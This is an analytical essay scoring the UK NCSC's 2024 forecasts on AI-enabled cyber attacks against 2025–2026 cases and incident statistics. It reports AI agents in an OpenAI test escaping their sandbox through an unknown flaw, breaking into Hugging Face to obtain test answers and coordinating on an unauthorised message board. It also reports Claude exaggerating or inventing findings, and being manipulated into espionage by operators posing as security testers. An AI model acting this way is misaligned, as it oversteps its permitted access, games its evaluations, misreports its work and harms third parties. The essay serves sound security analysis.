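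Anthropic has given inconsistent accounts of how much of this campaign Claude ran on its own. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The Verge, in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop". The August report supports the later account, because the criminal had given the agent written instructions on preferred methods. However, the later account also made Anthropic's next case look more striking.

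That case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

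Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from research to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic's summary of the same name (2025) says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. The human share of the time was therefore about 3–4% (pairing two minutes with one hour, and ten minutes with four hours), so the percentage depends heavily on what one counts.

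It also leaves out the work of building the system that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that this was the hardest part and took a lot of human labour. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI, but he called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

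Outside experts complained mainly about the missing evidence. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that investigators normally release so other organisations can look for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17% and noted that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with technology firms and research labs.

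The criticism weakens the claim about China more than the claim about automation. Anthropic could see what its own model did, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's estimate of how much the humans did elsewhere. Anthropic also made at least one error. It first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when the true rate was often several per second.

### What the cases mean for the malware forecasts

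In 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI could generate malware able to evade detection only if it was trained on high-quality exploit data. The 2025 cases are evidence against this. The extortionist used an ordinary commercial agent to hide a known tool from Microsoft's antivirus software, and the agent suggested other methods when the first attempts failed. The ransomware seller also got evasion methods from Claude, and neither of them is reported to have trained a model.

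General models had very likely already learned from public writing about exploits and evasion, so a defender of the NCSC could say that they met its condition. But then every leading model meets it, and it no longer restricts anyone. The NCSC evidently expected the condition to be restrictive, since its next sentence was about states with large malware collections.

It is less clear how well the evasion worked. Anthropic described the methods but published no test against current security products. Raz and colleagues argued that PromptLock would defeat traditional defences because the model wrote different code on every run. Yet ESET listed detection names for all seven samples it found. The program that requests the scripts can still be recognised even when the scripts change.

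The seller's case is also the best test of claim 3, in which the NCSC judged it 80–90% likely that any uplift in malware development would be limited to people who were already capable. The seller apparently had little skill and made the malware, instead of buying it, before the January 2026 deadline. If Anthropic read the logs correctly, the claim is false. The NCSC's table, where it forecast a moderate uplift in tools for novices, was more accurate than its text.

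One seller without known victims hardly shows that novices have become a serious ransomware threat, and skilled people clearly gained too. In another of Anthropic's August cases, a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well relied on Claude to write malware, and samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. But the NCSC's "restricted to" is a strong phrase, and the agency could have said instead that skilled attackers would gain most.

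The table was less accurate on lateral movement through a network, where it predicted no uplift for novices and minimal uplift for everyone else. In both the extortion and espionage campaigns, Claude tested stolen passwords and helped the intruders reach further systems. The extortion campaign also fits the general idea behind claim 2, that AI-assisted access would add to ransomware, but the NCSC's argument relied on phishing, whereas this criminal scanned for weak remote-access systems. Showing whether AI raised the total number of attacks would require overall figures, not just this campaign's seventeen victims.

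Claim 4, that AI would improve existing techniques without creating novel ones, has held up well so far. LameHug arrived in a phishing email and copied documents, and the espionage group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. PromptFlux uses a new method to change its code and avoid detection, but malware developers have long done this by other means. QuietVault comes closest to an exception, but it exploits the victim's own AI tools, which the NCSC had treated separately as an additional line of attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), again described productivity gains in research, social engineering and malware development during late 2025.

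Claim 5, that criminals will get around AI safeguards and sell the resulting tools, has partial support. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the underground market for AI tools matured during 2025, with subscriptions and free versions that carried advertisements. Almost every notable product offered help with phishing. Google also saw attackers get past Gemini's refusals by posing as students or as players in a hacking competition, but its examples were state-linked groups working for themselves. The ransomware seller sold software made with AI rather than access to an AI tool. The claim looks likely to come true by its deadline of May 2027, if it hasn't already.

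### Scoring the forecast on automation

The forecast in Claim 6 was a 25–35% chance of a fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack. One simple way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

With "unlikely" read as 30%, the forecast scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if no such attack occurs by the deadline and (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if one does. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. A bolder forecast of 15% would score 0.02 if no attack occurs and 0.72 if one does.

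A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true chance was 30%, a perfectly calibrated analyst would have an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, but would still score 0.49 in three cases out of ten.

The espionage campaign does not fit the NCSC's wording, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps. A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI (2026) was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards removed. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, except for a service that let them install software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them.

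*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's fuller account from August, reports that the agents used publicly exposed credentials and further unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain limited private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Many of the agents already had the right answer, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

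| Part of the claim | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real victim | Yes | Yes |
| AI carried out every stage | No, people chose the targets | Yes, including the choice of target |
| No person directing it | No, people approved key steps | Yes, though people had set the test |
| Advanced | Doubtful, mostly standard tools | Yes, it combined previously unknown flaws |
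| Before May 2027 | Yes | Yes |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part, said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) classes the incident as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

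The main objection to counting this incident is that no hostile group was involved. The NCSC was assessing the threat from states and criminals, but in this case a company lost control of a test. OpenAI had also told the models to exploit software, weakened their refusals and paid for a great deal of computing, all of which a criminal would have to arrange first.

But the forecast does not specify who the attacker must be, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The NCSC reasoned that skilled people would need to stay involved, but this attack did not need them. By the forecast's wording, the event has happened and the score is 0.49. Someone who limits the forecast to hostile attackers can leave it open until May 2027.

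The NCSC's Claim 3, on who would benefit from AI in malware development, had a midpoint of 85%. If the ransomware seller counts as a counterexample, it scores (0.85 − 0)², or 0.72, which is worse than this forecast's score even on the stricter reading.

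## Checking the forecasts against ransomware and incident figures

The NCSC's main forecast in 2024 was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks by January 2026. Individual cases from 2025 can't show whether that forecast was right. Testing it requires counting attacks the same way each year, from before the forecast until January 2026, and estimating how many would have happened without AI.

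The last of these is the hardest to get. A criminal who polished a phishing email with a chatbot might have broken in anyway, so counting the attacks that involved AI would overstate its effect. Investigators could take a random sample of incidents and judge which ones depended on AI, or researchers could check whether attacks where AI helps a lot grew faster than attacks where it helps little. The NCSC's yearly counts don't include either kind of analysis.

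### The NCSC's incident counts

The NCSC's incident team receives reports of attacks, selects those that need its support and grades them by severity. The top three grades count as "nationally significant", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*, which also gives the 2025 counts. Insurance Times describes these incidents as those that seriously affect a large organisation or government, or that pose a considerable risk to central government or essential services. The earlier figures in the table come from the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), and the latest come from *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026). Each year runs from September to August, and the figures in brackets show the change from the previous year.

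| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 |
| 2024 | 1,957 (−2%) | 430 (+16%) | 89 (+44%) |
| 2025 | 1,727 (−12%) | 429 (no real change) | 204 (+129%) |
| 2026 | 1,831 (+6%) | 337 (−21%) | 80 (−61%) |

The year to August 2023 is the natural baseline, and the year to August 2025 is the only one that falls wholly within the forecast period. Between them, reports fell by 14% while nationally significant incidents more than tripled. At face value, these figures contradict the NCSC's forecast about volume but support its forecast about impact.

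Neither number is very reliable, because reports depend on whether victims come forward and on how the NCSC collects them. In the year to August 2023, reports rose 64% from 1,226, but the NCSC attributed the increase to a change in data collection and warned against comparing that year with earlier ones.

The NCSC supported almost exactly as many incidents in 2025 as in 2024, but the share it graded nationally significant rose from 21% to 48%, then fell to 24% in 2026. The swing could be real, since a single flaw in a popular product can endanger many large organisations at once. It could also come from how staff applied the grades. The definition seems to have stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, because both totals combine the "significant" and "highly significant" grades and the 2025 total included no national emergencies.

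The 2026 figure has the same label as the 2025 one, but the 61% drop is a fall in serious attacks only if the NCSC graded incidents the same way in both years. Even if it did, 2025 looks like the exception. The 80 incidents in 2026 are 10% below the 2024 figure and 29% above the 2023 one, so whether the trend is up or down depends on the baseline year.

In June 2026 Horne said that the NCSC had managed about 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) dates them to January to May 2026, but Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* gives the period as the twelve months to May. The longer period is more plausible, because the NCSC supported 337 incidents of every kind in the year to August, and 200 infrastructure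 cases in five months would leave only 137 for all other incidents. Computer Weekly's headline also attributes all 200 to hostile states, although Horne's estimate of three-quarters would make it about 150.

New Zealand offers a rough comparison, and its incident counts stayed close to flat from the third quarter of 2025 to early 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025* reports 1,249 incidents, its *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* reports 1,131, and its *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, which covers early 2026, reports 1,164. Reported losses fell by about three-quarters and then rose by 76% over the same quarters, because a few large cases dominate them. In the third quarter, 56 incidents accounted for 97% of the money lost.

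### Ransomware surveys, leak sites and payments

The NCSC's overall caseload is a poor measure of ransomware, which accounted for only 13 of the 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024. Reports of ransomware to the NCSC rose by 7% that year, from 297 to 317. The count leaves out victims who told neither the NCSC nor its partners, as well as attacks that the NCSC helped to stop. The NCSC sent organisations 542 individual warnings that year, more than twice as many as the year before, and almost half concerned early signs of ransomware.

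The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey includes victims who never contacted the NCSC. In the 2025 edition, the estimated share of businesses that had suffered a ransomware crime in the previous year rose from under 0.5% to 1%, or about 19,000 businesses. But the survey covered only about 2,000 businesses, so 1% is about twenty, and the trend would have changed if a few respondents had answered differently. The survey also relies on respondents knowing what happened to their employer, and provides little information about the largest attacks.

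Researchers also count the victims that gangs name on their leak sites. These counts are available quickly and cover many countries, but the gangs supply the data. A gang can invent victims or relist old ones to look more successful, and a victim who pays promptly may never be listed.

Payment totals have nearly the opposite gap. Analysts trace cryptocurrency to wallets they have linked to ransomware gangs, so they miss victims who refused to pay and payments to unidentified wallets. Totals for past years therefore tend to rise as analysts identify more wallets. The NCSC put global payments in 2023 at more than $1 billion. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that payments had fallen by about 35% in 2024, to roughly $814 million, even though leak sites had named more victims than in any earlier year.

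Ransom payments can fall while the number of named victims rises, even if attacks increase. Suppose that gangs attack 1,000 organisations in a year, 40% of them pay an average of $500,000, and the gangs name the rest. That makes $200 million in payments and 600 named victims. If attacks rise by 20% to 1,200 the next year but only 25% of victims pay, at the same average, payments fall by 25% to $150 million and the number of named victims rises by 50% to 900.

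The NCSC forecast that AI-assisted access would likely add to ransomware. A reader could pick a rising series to support that forecast or a falling one to dispute it. None of the measures records how the attackers got in or whether AI helped them, which is what the forecast was about.

### The 2024 indicator

The NCSC wrote in January 2024 that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks "will indicate" that attackers are using AI effectively.

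Even if effective use of AI makes a rise in attacks more likely, a rise doesn't establish that attackers are using AI effectively, because attacks can also rise for other reasons. Suppose an analyst starts out 50% confident that attackers are using AI effectively. The analyst thinks a rise has an 80% chance if they are and a 60% chance if they aren't, since attacks often rise anyway. After seeing a rise, the analyst should be (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 57%, confident that they are. That increase of seven percentage points is too small to justify the words "will indicate".

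The increase had several other possible causes. In the year to August 2024, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws, in products from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and caused six nationally significant incidents, equal to more than a fifth of the year's increase of 27. The NCSC also judged that Russia had almost certainly intensified its operations against Ukraine and its allies, and described a growing commercial market in intrusion tools that need little skill. In 2025, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, a substantial share of incidents involved advanced persistent threat actors, meaning states and other highly capable groups, which had the skill to cause serious incidents long before chatbots existed.

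Police action can raise or lower the figures for reasons unrelated to AI. In February 2024 the NCA and its foreign partners took control of the infrastructure of LockBit, then the leading ransomware group. A takedown like this should reduce attacks at first. But the criminals who rented LockBit's software can move to other groups or start new ones, and new groups have a reason to attack and name many victims quickly to build a reputation.

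Weak defences also contribute to incidents. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025), Jarnecki treated that year's 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents, from 12 to 18, as a reason to doubt whether British policy was improving security fast enough. That reading is reasonable whether or not AI contributed to the rise.

The indicator also gives implausible results when applied to the NCSC's own numbers. Serious incidents more than doubled in 2025, which would mean that attackers had learned to use AI well. Serious incidents then fell by 61% in 2026, which would mean that attackers had become worse at using it, even though the models improved greatly that year. The number of reports moved the opposite way, falling in 2025 and rising in 2026. The yearly counts do not measure the complexity of attacks.

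A fall in incidents is equally poor evidence that AI had no effect. If attackers make 10,000 attempts and 1% succeed, there are 100 incidents. If AI then helps them make 15,000 attempts, while better defences cut the success rate to 0.6%, there are 90. The count falls by 10%, but without the extra attempts it would have been 60, so AI has added 30 incidents.

By the end of 2024, the NCSC was already writing that many states and criminals were "using artificial intelligence (AI) to increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks. This is believable as a description of what attackers were trying to do. To show that they had succeeded, the NCSC would have needed to count the attacks that AI had made possible, and its review's incident figures include no such count.

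### Familiar methods and the 80% claim

Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on familiar methods. Constantin lists known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords and social engineering. For large organisations, 88% of incidents began with the exploitation of a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or the exploitation of a remote service. According to Computer Weekly, Horne said in June that "far too many significant incidents" were possible because basic protections were missing. NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) recommends those protections as still the best way to repel many commodity attacks.

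The 88% figure is good evidence against a wave of new kinds of attack, but it is almost no help in estimating how many attacks of existing kinds AI made possible, because an attacker's way in doesn't show whether AI helped. A phishing email written by a model is still phishing, and the NCSC had forecast all along that AI would mainly improve existing techniques.

At the other extreme, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, classed roughly 80% of about 2,800 ransomware attacks as AI-driven. Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who had also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, objected that the paper attributed AI use to almost every major ransomware group without evidence, and pointed out that it even included Emotet, a malware operation from years earlier. Marcus Hutchins, known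 for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, ridiculed the paper's methods. MIT Sloan took the paper down in autumn 2025 and said it was being updated in response to reviews.

The 80% figure should not be used to judge the NCSC's forecasts. Even a reliable figure for AI use would not show how many attacks AI caused, because gangs that use AI might have carried out the same attacks without it. For example, if 80% of ransomware attackers used a chatbot to translate their ransom notes, AI might still have caused no additional attacks.

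More useful evidence comes from people watching for a surge in attacks in 2026. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In November, he reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found. These observations cover only a few months and come without figures. But they concern the exploitation of software flaws, where the NCSC expected AI to matter most, and officials who were warning of danger had strong reason to mention a surge if they had seen one.

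### Delayed effects and AI in defence

The agencies' best reply is that new AI capabilities take time to cause harm. A criminal has to get hold of a capable model, work out how to use it and find someone worth attacking. Victims may then take months to notice an intrusion, and longer to report it. The latest NCSC figures stop in August 2026, before the AISI tests in which two models broke into a hardened network unaided. In November, Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks "in the coming months", which is consistent with such a delay.

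This is a good reason not to be reassured by the 2026 figures, but it is a much weaker defence of the 2024 forecast, which had a deadline. An increase in 2027 would justify the NCSC's concern but would come later than it forecast.

The second part of the reply is that defenders use AI too, as the NCSC pointed out in 2024, and record patching in 2026 suggests that AI helps them. This argument is weaker for the forecast period itself, because the NCSC wrote in its 2024 review that the country's ability to defend itself "has not kept up with the threat". It can hardly argue, then, that improving defences hid a large AI-driven increase that year.

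Relying on this reply also has a drawback. If the forecast meant that attacks would rise after allowing for better defences, the yearly counts are relevant evidence, and they are mixed. If it meant only that there would be more attacks than if attackers had no AI, it is probably true, but no incident count could have shown it to be false.
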